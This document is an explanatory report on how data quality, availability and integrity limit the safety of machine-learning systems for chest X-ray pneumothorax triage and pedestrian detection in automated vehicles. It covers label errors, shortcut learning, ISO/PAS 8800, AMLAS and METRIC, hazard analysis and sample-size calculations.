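# Data quality, availability and integrity as constraints on safe AI in medicine and transport

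## How diagnostic and driving systems depend on data

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from recorded examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Software that reads chest X-rays learns from old X-rays and the diagnoses that went with them. Software that detects pedestrians learns from road recordings on which an annotator (a person or another program) has marked the pedestrians. Developers test the finished software on more recorded examples, and then hospitals and carmakers run it on live images. Bad data can cause harm at each of these stages. During testing, it can also give an unsafe system a good score, and then nobody looks for the fault.

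### Learning from labels

An image model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in pixel values and produces a score between 0 and 1. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares the score with the label (the answer attached to that example), calculates a penalty, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. A common penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer. If an X-ray is labelled "collapsed lung" and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 1.20. At 0.9 it would be 0.11, so training pushes the score up.

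This procedure does not check the label against the patient. If the lung has collapsed but the label reads "normal", a model that correctly gives collapse a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 2.30, and training pushes it towards the wrong answer. One bad label among thousands has little effect, but when labels are wrong in a consistent way, the model learns the error as readily as any other pattern.

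Developers split their examples into sets before training begins. They use the training data to adjust the model's weights. A smaller share, which machine-learning researchers call validation data, helps them choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test data until the end, because a model can memorise its training examples and score very well on them but fail on anything new. Operational data is the live data the system receives later, in the clinic or on the road.

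In machine learning, "validation" means a developer's check during training. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the word has a nearly opposite meaning in software engineering, where it is an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. The US Food and Drug Administration, which clears medical devices for sale, avoids the confusion in its glossary by calling the data used for the developer's check "tuning data".

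### Two data pipelines

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal, but X-rays that show it often wait in a queue to be read. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) measured an average delay of an hour and a half at a university hospital in Munich between taking such an X-ray and reporting on it. An experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. This delay creates demand for triage software, which flags suspicious X-rays so that a radiologist can open them sooner.

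The Munich team's work is a fair example of a data pipeline, the steps from collecting data to live use. The team searched radiology reports from 2010 to 2018, exported the matching images from the hospital's picture archive and checked them by hand. When they were unsure about a very small collapse, they consulted the patient's history and earlier scans. They ended up with 1,526 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 4,587 without, half for training and half for evaluation. Two medical students and several radiology experts traced the outline of each collapse on the training images, and expert radiologists verified every outline. Even so, the hospital supplied only about 3% of the 75,067 images used to train the final version, and the rest came from public collections and other clinics.

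Data takes a much shorter path once a system is in use. The FDA (2026) cleared one tool of this type, CXRDetectAI, in July. It receives each X-ray automatically from the hospital archive and marks it "critical" or "routine" in about nine seconds when it runs in the cloud. The radiologist still reads every image.

The pedestrian detector in a self-driving car often combines cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), written by a team at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes how the dataset for such a detector is built. Engineers use the safety standard ISO/PAS 8800 to specify what the dataset must contain, then choose and place the sensors. They plan routes that fill gaps in the dataset with as little driving as possible. A model that handles both images and text selects the useful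 stretches of recording. Large labelling models, too slow or bulky to run in the car, then draw boxes around objects, and other programs check the boxes.

After a model is trained, tested and released, scenes it got wrong go back to the annotators, and the next version learns from the corrected labels. Engineers call this loop a data flywheel. Abbaspour and colleagues put Tesla's intake for this loop at more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving.

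### Quality, availability and integrity

Data is of good quality when it is accurate and complete enough for its intended use. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) inspected images from two large public X-ray collections and found a picture of a skull labelled with lung diseases in the Spanish collection PadChest. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found labelling errors in KITTI, a widely used public set of German street scenes. It compared the original annotations with fresh, careful ones and found that at least 18% of pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate.

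Availability means that developers can get enough of the data they need, and that a model in use receives its inputs when it needs them. PadChest holds 160,861 X-rays, but of the 21,770 that Pedersen and colleagues set aside for testing, only 82 showed a collapsed lung, and only four of those came from one of the two makes of scanner. Four cases are too few to show how well a model works on that scanner. For pedestrian detectors, recordings of dangerous events are scarce. Few exist of a child running out between parked cars, and no one can stage it for real, so developers fill such gaps with simulated scenes.

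Data has integrity if no person or process has altered, corrupted or lost it without authorisation. Pedersen and colleagues also found an X-ray file that showed only an uneven grey, with no chest, and patients whose recorded sex differed between entries. In a car the damage can be harder to see. Suppose a software fault shifts the lidar's clock by a tenth of a second. At 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres in that time, so the laser points from a pedestrian no longer line up with the camera image, although each recording looks normal by itself.

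### Counting right and wrong answers

The FDA (2023) published the test results of qXR-PTX-PE, a triage tool from the Indian company Qure.ai. The test used 613 X-rays from US hospitals that had supplied no training data. Three chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, provided the reference standard, the answers the test treated as correct.

| | Tool flagged it | Tool did not flag it | Total |
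|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 190 | 11 | 201 |
| No collapsed lung | 15 | 397 | 412 |
| Total | 205 | 408 | 613 |

Sensitivity, which driving engineers call recall, is the share of true cases that the tool finds, here 190 of 201 (94.5%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 397 of 412 (96.4%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 190 of 205 (92.7%).

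That precision would fall in an ordinary hospital, because a third of the test X-rays showed a collapsed lung and the condition is far rarer in routine work. If 2% of 10,000 X-rays showed one, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would find 189 of the 200 true cases and raise 357 false alarms, for a precision of 35%. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* measured a precision of 23% for another product, on patients with a prevalence of 2.0%. That product's sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 95%.

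Specificity makes no sense for a pedestrian detector, because a street scene contains no countable set of "non-pedestrians". Engineers use average precision instead. The detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score, and a box counts as a hit if it overlaps a labelled pedestrian closely enough. Picture a street with four pedestrians and a detector that outputs five boxes. In order of confidence, the first, second and fourth are hits, the third and fifth are false alarms, and one pedestrian goes undetected. Precision at the moment of each hit is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the undetected pedestrian contributes zero. The average over four pedestrians is 0.688, or 68.8 on the usual scale of 100. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth this calculation, but the idea is the same.)

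### How a defect does harm

A model can learn something false from a defect in its training data. ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and most of its patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain is much easier to see on an X-ray than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. A model that learns to find drains will agree with the labels most of the time.

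Defects in test data distort measurements of a model's performance. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on the ChestX-ray14 dataset to detect collapsed lungs, which are often treated with a chest drain. The model's AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist reviewed the cases the model had missed and noticed that many had no drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was high because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. Patients without a drain are mostly untreated and their lives are at risk, so they are the patients a triage tool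 most needs to identify.

The faulty test therefore hid what the model had wrongly learned. Had the test X-rays shown only untreated patients, the developers would have seen a score near 0.77 and gone back to the training data. Such problems are commonly hidden because developers usually take training and test data from the same collection, so both share its faults. Testing on data from elsewhere can reveal them. CheXNet, a well-known model also trained on ChestX-ray14, had a published AUC of up to 0.889 for collapsed lungs. Rueckel and colleagues found that such models reached at most 0.778 on their Munich patients, with a strong bias towards drains. Some of that drop probably comes from harder images, as the Munich patients were all lying down.

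The same applies to the street with four pedestrians. Suppose the undetected one is half hidden behind a van, and the annotators tend to skip people like that. The training labels then train the detector to ignore them, and the test labels omit them too. With three labelled pedestrians instead of four, average precision rises from 68.8 to 91.7, though the detector still misses the same person. If the annotators had instead skipped the second pedestrian, whom the detector did find, the score would have dropped to 50. Random label errors tend to make a detector look worse than it is, but errors that the detector shares are more dangerous because they make it look better.

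The last way data can cause harm is through live input. A sound model with accurate test results will still give a wrong answer if mud covers the camera or a laboratory value arrives in the wrong unit. Testing on recorded data cannot rule this out, because the fault occurs after the test.

### Where medicine and driving differ

Labelling data costs more in medicine than in driving. Almost anyone can recognise a pedestrian, so carmakers can have software draw the boxes and use people only for difficult scenes, but identifying a small collapsed lung takes a radiologist. To avoid that expense, the makers of ChestX-ray14 used software to extract diagnoses from written reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody verified those labels image by image.

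Hospitals record data to treat people, and the gaps in their records are not random. Anghel, Anghel and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* that a laboratory value may be missing because the patient did not seem ill enough to need the test. With a test fleet, by contrast, engineers choose what data to record.

The correct answer also tends to become available sooner in driving than in diagnosis. A car that mistakes a distant pedestrian for a signpost will often record a clear view a second or two later, which shows the error. An X-ray reading may never be confirmed. A CT scan can settle whether a lung had collapsed, but many patients never have one. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* included only patients who had a CT scan as well as an X-ray, which probably tilted its sample towards severe cases.

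Privacy is the main barrier to sharing hospital data. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 chest X-rays from their own institution but did not release them because the images may contain protected health information. Device makers have to obtain such images from hospitals or buy them from suppliers. Street recordings also raise privacy questions because they show faces and number plates, but the manufacturer usually owns its fleet's recordings and has commercial reasons to keep them private.

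Errors also hurt people on different timescales. If the tool misses a collapsed lung, the image stays in the ordinary queue, and a radiologist reads it perhaps an hour and a half later. That delay can be dangerous, but a person still checks the image. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, and a fully automated one may have no driver to brake.

### Models whose data is harder to inspect

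Both fields are moving towards larger and more general models. In medicine these are foundation models, which learn from huge, mostly unlabelled datasets before a developer adapts them to a task. In early 2026 the FDA cleared a CT triage tool from Aidoc that detects collapsed lungs, among other conditions. Innolitics' device record *BriefCase-Triage* (2026) lists the tool's algorithm as one that Aidoc adapted from a foundation model.

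Li and colleagues tested eight foundation models. One, BiomedCLIP, was trained on 15 million image-text pairs from scientific articles. Another had already been exposed to the collapsed-lung dataset the team used for testing. The models' size did not solve the known problem of relying on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs. One model reached a sensitivity of 0.967 on small collapsed lungs when a chest tube was visible. Without a tube, no model did better than guessing until the team retrained the whole network for the task. Even then, the model that had reached 0.967 with a tube reached only 0.720 without one.

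Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end model, a single learned system that turns sensor readings into a planned path. A conventional self-driving car first detects pedestrians and then plans around them, so engineers can compare the boxes its detector draws around pedestrians with the labelled ones. Abbaspour and colleagues describe end-to-end systems that plan without an explicit detection step. Such a system can learn from recordings of human driving, but if it overlooks a pedestrian, engineers can't find the error by checking for a missing box.

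## Writing data requirements from the intended use

A dataset requirement is a checkable statement of what a dataset must contain or how accurate it must be. For example, the developer of a triage tool might write, before choosing test data, that at least half of the collapsed lungs in it must have no chest drain. A radiologist can then count the drains in a collection such as ChestX-ray14 and reject it.

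Dataset requirements start from a description of where the system will work. For a medical device, this is the intended use, meaning the patients, setting and purpose the maker has in mind. For an automated vehicle, engineers write an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the roads, weather, light and speeds the system has to handle. Both descriptions are too general to check a dataset against. For example, nobody can work out from "urban streets, day and night" how many children to record, or at what distance.

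### From a hazard to a list of images

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) does this work in full for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The operational design domain (ODD) is limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, at most 70 km/h, with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. The paper identifies two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something else, which can also kill because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

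To address the risk of missing a pedestrian, the team started from the requirement that the car brake when a collision is imminent. The camera software must therefore recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar picks up an object less than four seconds from impact. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the team's performance targets of 93% accuracy within 80 metres and no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50. The images must therefore show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and at every pace from standing still to 15 km/h. Each box drawn around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that could.

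Borg and colleagues recorded these links in a traceability matrix, a table with 12 software requirements as rows and 19 data requirements as columns, and a cross wherever a data requirement supports a software requirement. An empty column would mean that someone is collecting data for no stated reason. An empty row would mean that no data requirement supports that software requirement, and SMIRK's matrix has two. One concerns processing speed, which no dataset can change. The other limits how often the software may miss a pedestrian within five consecutive frames. This second gap is harder to justify, since the training images surely affect how often that happens.

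Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives data requirements for a stop-sign detector from a limit on how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use this limit, the frame rate and the braking distance to work out that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They then convert that into a mean average precision of at least 0.90 and write five data requirements to support it. The conversion is the weakest step because average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, so a detector could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. Hawkins accepts that engineers have to justify the threshold against the original requirements.

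### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, defines a separate lifecycle for datasets. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a step short of a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which carmakers do under older standards. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the dataset lifecycle as having six stages.

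In the requirements stage, engineers write down what the dataset must contain to meet each safety requirement and cover each part of the ODD. In the design stage, they decide which sensors to use, how much data to simulate, what to store alongside each recording (time, weather, location, calibration) and how to divide the data into training and test sets. In the implementation stage, they collect, clean and label the data.

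Verification checks the dataset against the written requirements, and much of it can run automatically. In validation, engineers find out whether a dataset that meets the requirements suits its purpose, for example by trying the trained model in realistic scenes. "Validation" here has its software engineering sense and doesn't refer to the check during training. A dataset can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the requirements call for 500 recordings of pedestrians at night, a dataset with 500 recordings from well-lit shopping streets meets them, even if the detector then misses people on dark roads. Maintenance, the last stage, continues after release, as engineers watch for changes on the road and update the data.

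ISO also names nine properties that a dataset should have, and engineers derive further requirements from them. The table shows approximate matches between these properties and two other lists, AMLAS and METRIC.

| What someone has to check | ISO/PAS 8800 | AMLAS | METRIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings and labels are right | accuracy, correctness | accurate | device error, human-induced error |
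| Every condition in scope is present | completeness | complete | variety, coverage |
| The mix of cases suits the place of use | representativeness | relevant, balanced | variety, depth of data, class balance |
| The data is still current | temporality | no separate criterion | age, currency |
| Test data is separate from training data | independence | a rule for creating datasets | no dimension |
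| Nothing has corrupted the data | integrity | no separate criterion | data poisoning |
| Others can retrace and repeat the work | traceability, verifiability | a log of decisions | traceability |

Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of the nine properties in the documentation of well-known public driving datasets. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all had explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. None had more than partial evidence of accuracy, completeness or representativeness, the properties that matter most when a system fails to detect a child. KITTI's faulty pedestrian annotations are consistent with these gaps.

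### AMLAS and METRIC

AMLAS is a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Its four criteria for data, which include relevance and balance, are shorter and easier to turn into requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) illustrates relevance with an X-ray tool for British hospitals, whose training images should come from the types of machine they use. It illustrates balance with a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, which was trained on data in which 93.6% of patients were male. A dataset can have equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and still be unbalanced in this way.

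The completeness criterion can call for more combinations of conditions than developers can collect data for. The guidance gives the example of a road-sign detector with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Hawkins requires images of "each viable combination" of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels listed for these make 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 kinds of sign. The whole collection had about 52,000 images, so it could meet the requirement only if many of those combinations were not viable. Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and filled the gap with synthetic ones. AMLAS also allows incomplete coverage, provided that developers identify the missing combinations and explain why the system is safe without them.

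In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies and reduced the 383 terms they found for aspects of data quality to 15 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. They recommend starting with six dimensions: the variety of patients and sources, the amount of data, the balance between classes, human error, differences between subgroups, and how much each input contributes to the answer.

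METRIC has no measures or thresholds, so a developer still has to choose a measure, apply it and decide whether the result is good enough for the intended use. It is best used as a checklist. It also uses some terms differently from AMLAS. For example, completeness in METRIC refers to missing values, so a table of adult patients with every cell filled in is complete, but under AMLAS the same table is incomplete if the tool is also meant for children. Readers of a safety document that calls a dataset complete therefore need to check which meaning is intended.

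### Four ways to find what is missing

Requirements written from an operational design domain (ODD) tend to omit what their writers took for granted. Safety engineers have several older methods for finding such omissions, and Abbaspour and colleagues apply four of these methods to datasets.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group goes through a plan item by item and applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the item "children at dusk", the group would consider a dataset with no children at dusk, one with far fewer than in daylight, and one whose annotators labelled the children as something else. HAZOP is good at finding gaps before anyone has paid for data. However, it is slow, and it covers only the items that participants think to list, so a group could overlook children on scooters.

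Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its causes. For example, a car hits a child because the detector missed the child and the driver did not brake. The detector missed the child because the training data had few small figures in poor light, or because annotators had skipped them. Engineers can assign probabilities to the branches. If the detector misses 7% of children and the driver fails to react to 1%, both fail in 0.07% of cases, but only if the failures are independent. At dusk they are probably not, because poor light affects both the driver and the camera. Fault trees also cover only accidents that someone has already identified.

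Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The team starts with each part of the dataset, or each step in making it, and works out how it could fail and what would happen as a result. FMEA is the method most likely to catch mundane mistakes, such as an export from the hospital archive that drops the field for the patient's position. Because it considers failures one at a time, it can miss pairs of failures that are dangerous only in combination.

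Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find decisions that are unsafe in some circumstances even when every part works properly. For example, if they retrain a detector on the scenes where it was least confident, the new training data will not include a child whom the detector overlooked with full confidence. The other methods could easily miss this problem because no part has failed. STPA takes expertise, and it generates so many scenarios that teams struggle to decide which matter.

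Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods, with HAZOP and STPA early on and the other two for detailed checks. They compare them by judgement, without counting the gaps each finds in a real dataset, so it is hard to say how much a team would lose by using only two.

### A child crossing at dusk

SMIRK's ODD excludes dusk, so this example uses a different car, one meant for residential streets at up to 50 km/h from early morning until after dark. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a child who crosses at dusk. If the system needs half a second to react and the car slows by 5 metres per second every second on a wet road, it travels 7 metres before braking and 19 while braking. That totals 26 metres, so with a small margin the detector must recognise the child from at least 30 metres away.

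That distance determines what the images must show. On a camera like SMIRK's, with an image 752 pixels wide and a 45-degree field of view, a child 1.1 metres tall is 33 pixels high at 30 metres, and an adult 1.75 metres tall is 52. Production cameras have far more pixels, but the ratio between the two heights is the same, so recordings of adults at dusk cannot replace recordings of children.

"Dusk" also needs a definition that a program can apply. Astronomers define civil twilight as the time when the sun is up to 6 degrees below the horizon. In much of Europe it lasts a little over half an hour each evening, so a fleet that recorded evenly around the clock would get between 2% and 3% of its footage then. The requirement could now read:

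> The test data shall contain at least N separate crossings by children under 1.4 metres tall, in evening civil twilight, at distances from 10 to 40 metres, filmed with the production camera. In at least a third of them, the child shall step out from behind a parked vehicle.

The team uses a sample-size calculation to set N, the required number of crossings, based on the miss rate it has to rule out. The requirement is in crossings rather than frames because a five-second crossing recorded at ten frames per second produces 50 nearly identical frames. To check the requirement, the team runs a script that calculates the sun's height from the time and location of each recording and counts the crossings. People then look at a random sample to confirm that the child is there and has a correct label.

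The requirement has to name the test data because otherwise the whole collection can meet it even when one set contains no children. Borg and colleagues required images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD, and their simulator offered eight figures, one of them a child. Because images within a small ODD vary little, they kept each figure in a single set, and they put the child in the final test data. The detector therefore trained on three adults and no children, although the whole collection met the requirement. The training data for the car at dusk also needs its own version of the requirement.

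SMIRK's requirements also call for partly hidden pedestrians, but its empty road has no objects that could hide them. When the team tested this group, it counted pedestrians who touched the edge of the picture as partly hidden.

Nobody can stage these crossings for real. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* uses almost this case as its example of data that is impracticable to gather, and asks for a clear rationale for the gap. A team could film children from a parked car on a closed road, but the images would lack the blur of a moving camera. It could simulate the rest, within the simulator's limits. The simulator Borg and colleagues used had only one child, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. They based their list of likely pedestrians on the simulator's catalogue, which is reasonable for a demonstration but would be circular for a real street.

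### A bedside X-ray of a patient lying down

Suppose the intended use of a triage tool covers all adult chest X-rays in a hospital. Many of the sickest patients cannot stand, so a radiographer X-rays them in bed with a portable machine. When a standing patient has a collapsed lung, the escaped air rises to the top of the chest, where the edge of the lung shows as a fine line. When the patient is lying face up, the air spreads across the front of the chest and the line may not appear. The hazard is that the tool fails to flag such an X-ray and an intensive-care patient's scan waits in the ordinary queue.

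A requirement on overall sensitivity would not control this hazard. Suppose the tool has to find 90% of 200 collapsed lungs, 180 in standing patients and 20 in patients lying down. If it finds 176 of the 180 and 10 of the 20, it passes with a sensitivity of 93% but misses half of the cases in patients lying down.

The safety requirement must therefore set a separate sensitivity for patients lying down, and the dataset requirements follow from that. The test data must include enough X-rays of collapsed lungs in these patients from each model of portable machine in use, and most of those X-rays must show no chest drain. It must also include normal X-rays of patients lying down, because a model can score well just by recognising the position if nearly all the normal X-rays show people standing. The training data must include the same groups.

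Developers could enlarge the dataset with cleaner images from the radiology department, but Schwabe and colleagues warn against this kind of substitution because a model trained on data with little noise may perform badly where there is more. Altering existing images also has limits. The AMLAS guidance describes a chest X-ray tool that must cope with images rotated by up to 15 degrees, so developers rotate each training image in one-degree steps in both directions. This produces 30 extra copies of every X-ray but adds no patients. The copies may well help the tool handle patients who lie crookedly, but rotating a standing patient's X-ray does not show air at the front of the chest, where it collects when a patient lies on their back.

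The check starts with the position recorded in each image file. Since that field can be blank or wrong, a radiographer should look at a random sample of the images. Discarding the files where the field is blank could remove the X-rays that matter most for the test, because staff may be most likely to skip it when the patient is very ill. Schwabe and colleagues include this problem, which they call "informative missingness", among their dimensions of data quality.

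### Requirements that are easy to pass

Abbaspour and colleagues give a sample requirement that, in essence, the real-world test data must include at least 2,200 frames. Anyone can verify this by counting, but at ten frames per second, 2,200 frames is only three minutes and 40 seconds of video, which a car could record on one empty road at noon. They want reviewers to trace the requirement back to a requirement on the AI system, but they give no reason for the number.

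Another of their examples requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, and the check reveals that 1,500 images were not annotated. Simple counts are easy to do and worth including because they catch such omissions, but they don't measure annotation quality, so 10,000 carelessly annotated images would pass.

Their requirement on hidden pedestrians is more worrying. It calls for annotated pedestrians to be no more than 70% hidden, and in the tests 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. Because there is only an upper limit, a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would pass, even though a child whose head just shows above a car bonnet would fail. There may be a good reason for a limit, as annotators cannot draw reliable boxes around people they can barely see. But a child emerging from behind a car is one of the main hazards,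 and a rule about annotation quality should not remove such cases from the data.

A number in a data requirement is useful if a reason connects it to a hazard. For example, "2,200 frames" could become "N crossings by children at dusk, because we must be able to detect a miss rate above 7%". If a manager later proposes halving N to save money, the engineers can work out what miss rate would then go unnoticed. Under AMLAS, developers record these reasons in a separate justification report. Each project has to set its own numbers, because ISO provides none. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, since uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast.

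### Conditions that nobody has listed

Everything described so far depends on someone having thought of the condition. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) accept in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that nobody can provide a complete set of inputs for a camera on open roads. So when a model fails a test, engineers usually study the conditions in which it failed, add them to the requirements and collect more data. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they must also take account of shortcomings that appear after release.

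Iteration is good practice and has no obvious alternative, but it has no natural end. Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at Bosch, describes in the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021) a detector that mistakes trees for pedestrians. The team adds more trees to the training data and retrains, then discovers another false pattern, and so on. Gauerhof says the team has to decide what behaviour is acceptable, which depends on the rest of the car. A tracking program, for example, may be able to reject an implausible pedestrian. Each round of retraining can also disrupt behaviour that engineers had already verified.

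Rare conditions are a harder problem because most are discovered only after release, with the public on the road. Suppose some combination of light, clothing and background makes the detector fail, and a car meets it on average once in 10 million miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles has about a 10% chance of meeting it at all. If 100,000 customers then drive 10,000 miles each in the first year, they will meet it about 100 times.

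Field data also contains only what somebody noticed or a program recorded. A car that brakes late for a child leaves a trace in its logs, but if the detector never registers the child, and the child steps back onto the kerb in time, the log may show an uneventful drive. Similarly, the manufacturer of an X-ray tool learns that it failed to flag a collapsed lung only if a radiologist finds the collapse, realises that the tool missed it and reports the error.

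## Judging how much data is enough

The requirement for children crossing at dusk left the number of crossings, N, to be set by a sample-size calculation. An assessor needs two such calculations. One shows how high the failure rate could still be after a test with no failures, and the other shows how many true cases a test needs to measure sensitivity within a chosen margin of error.

### A test with no misses

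Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of children, and the crossings are independent, meaning that a miss at one doesn't change the chance of a miss at another. The chance that it finds all *n* children is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of finding 300 out of 300 is about 5%. So if a detector finds all 300, either its miss rate is below 1% or it got a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Engineers call this 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

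For other values of *n*, the highest plausible miss rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives a rate of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is −3.00 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is the rule of three. It is too rough below about 30 trials, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. The PadChest test images included only four collapsed lungs from one make of scanner. A tool that found all four could still miss up to 53% of such cases.

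To rule out a miss rate above 7%, the team testing the car at dusk needs 3/0.07, or about 43, crossings with no misses. If a manager halves that to 21, a miss rate of 14% could go unnoticed.

A test that allows no misses can also fail a good detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 35% chance of missing at least one child in 43 crossings. The team can allow for this by accepting one miss, but then the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the test needs 68 crossings. The team has to decide how many misses to accept before testing starts, because if it keeps adding crossings until the detector passes, it will eventually pass a bad one.

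*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through a larger test of this type. A stop-sign detector must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss fewer than 0.2% of signs. On 100,000 images of stop signs, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. A test that allows no misses would need only about 4,600 images, but a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% would almost certainly fail it.

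Before testing, developers also have to fix the detector's threshold, the score above which it reports a pedestrian. If they choose it after seeing the test results, they can lower it until the misses disappear. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that this can make reliability look better than it is.

There is less agreement about what to conclude from a single failure late in a long test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses a Bayesian calculation, in which the assessor starts with a stated belief about the software and updates it using the test results. After a failure, the number of further successes the software needs depends on that starting belief and on whether the assessor knows what type of failure occurred. Under one set of assumptions, a single failure reduces the assessor's confidence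 to zero.

### Estimating sensitivity

For a triage tool nobody expects zero misses, so the assessor wants to know how accurately a test measures sensitivity. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula that Buderer published in 1996:

> true cases needed = 1.96² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *L*²

Here *S* is the expected sensitivity, *L* is the margin of error on either side, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0009, or 203 true cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, the team must collect about 203/0.02 = 10,150 consecutive scans to find that many. Estimating specificity to the same margin takes only about 207 scans, because almost all patients don't have the condition.

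Halving the margin from 3 points to 1.5 quadruples the sample, to 811 cases and more than 40,000 scans. The formula also slightly underestimates the sample needed when sensitivity is near 100%, because the uncertainty is then larger below the estimate than above it. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, on tests for an enzyme deficiency, lists 238 cases for the same sensitivity and a 3-point margin, whereas the formula gives 203.

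These numbers apply to each group for which the developer wants to state a sensitivity. If one in ten collapsed lungs occurs in a patient lying down, collecting 203 such cases would take about 101,500 consecutive scans, or nearly three years at a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day.

Developers usually search archives for positive cases instead of testing on consecutive patients. The Qure.ai test had 201 collapsed lungs among 613 X-rays, which gives its 94.5% sensitivity a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points. Searching archives is a reasonable way to save effort, but it tends to find the cases that somebody recognised and recorded. If the tool and the radiologists miss the same faint collapses, the estimated sensitivity will be too high even when the sample is large enough.

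Many studies do not report a sample-size calculation. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of 40 diagnostic studies published in five leading eye journals in 2005, which found that only one study reported one. Reported calculations are also worth checking. The protocol for a test of respiratory infections gave a target of 1,463 participants, but *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* repeated the calculation from the stated assumptions and got 1,383. The difference is harmless because the study exceeded both numbers. A more serious problem is that the calculation used an average prevalence across all the infections, so it could not ensure enough cases of the rare ones.

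### Sixty driving conditions

Suppose an operational design domain covers five kinds of weather, four levels of light and three types of road. That makes 60 combinations. To show that the miss rate is below 1% in each, the team needs 300 independent encounters with pedestrians, with no misses, per combination, or 18,000 in all.

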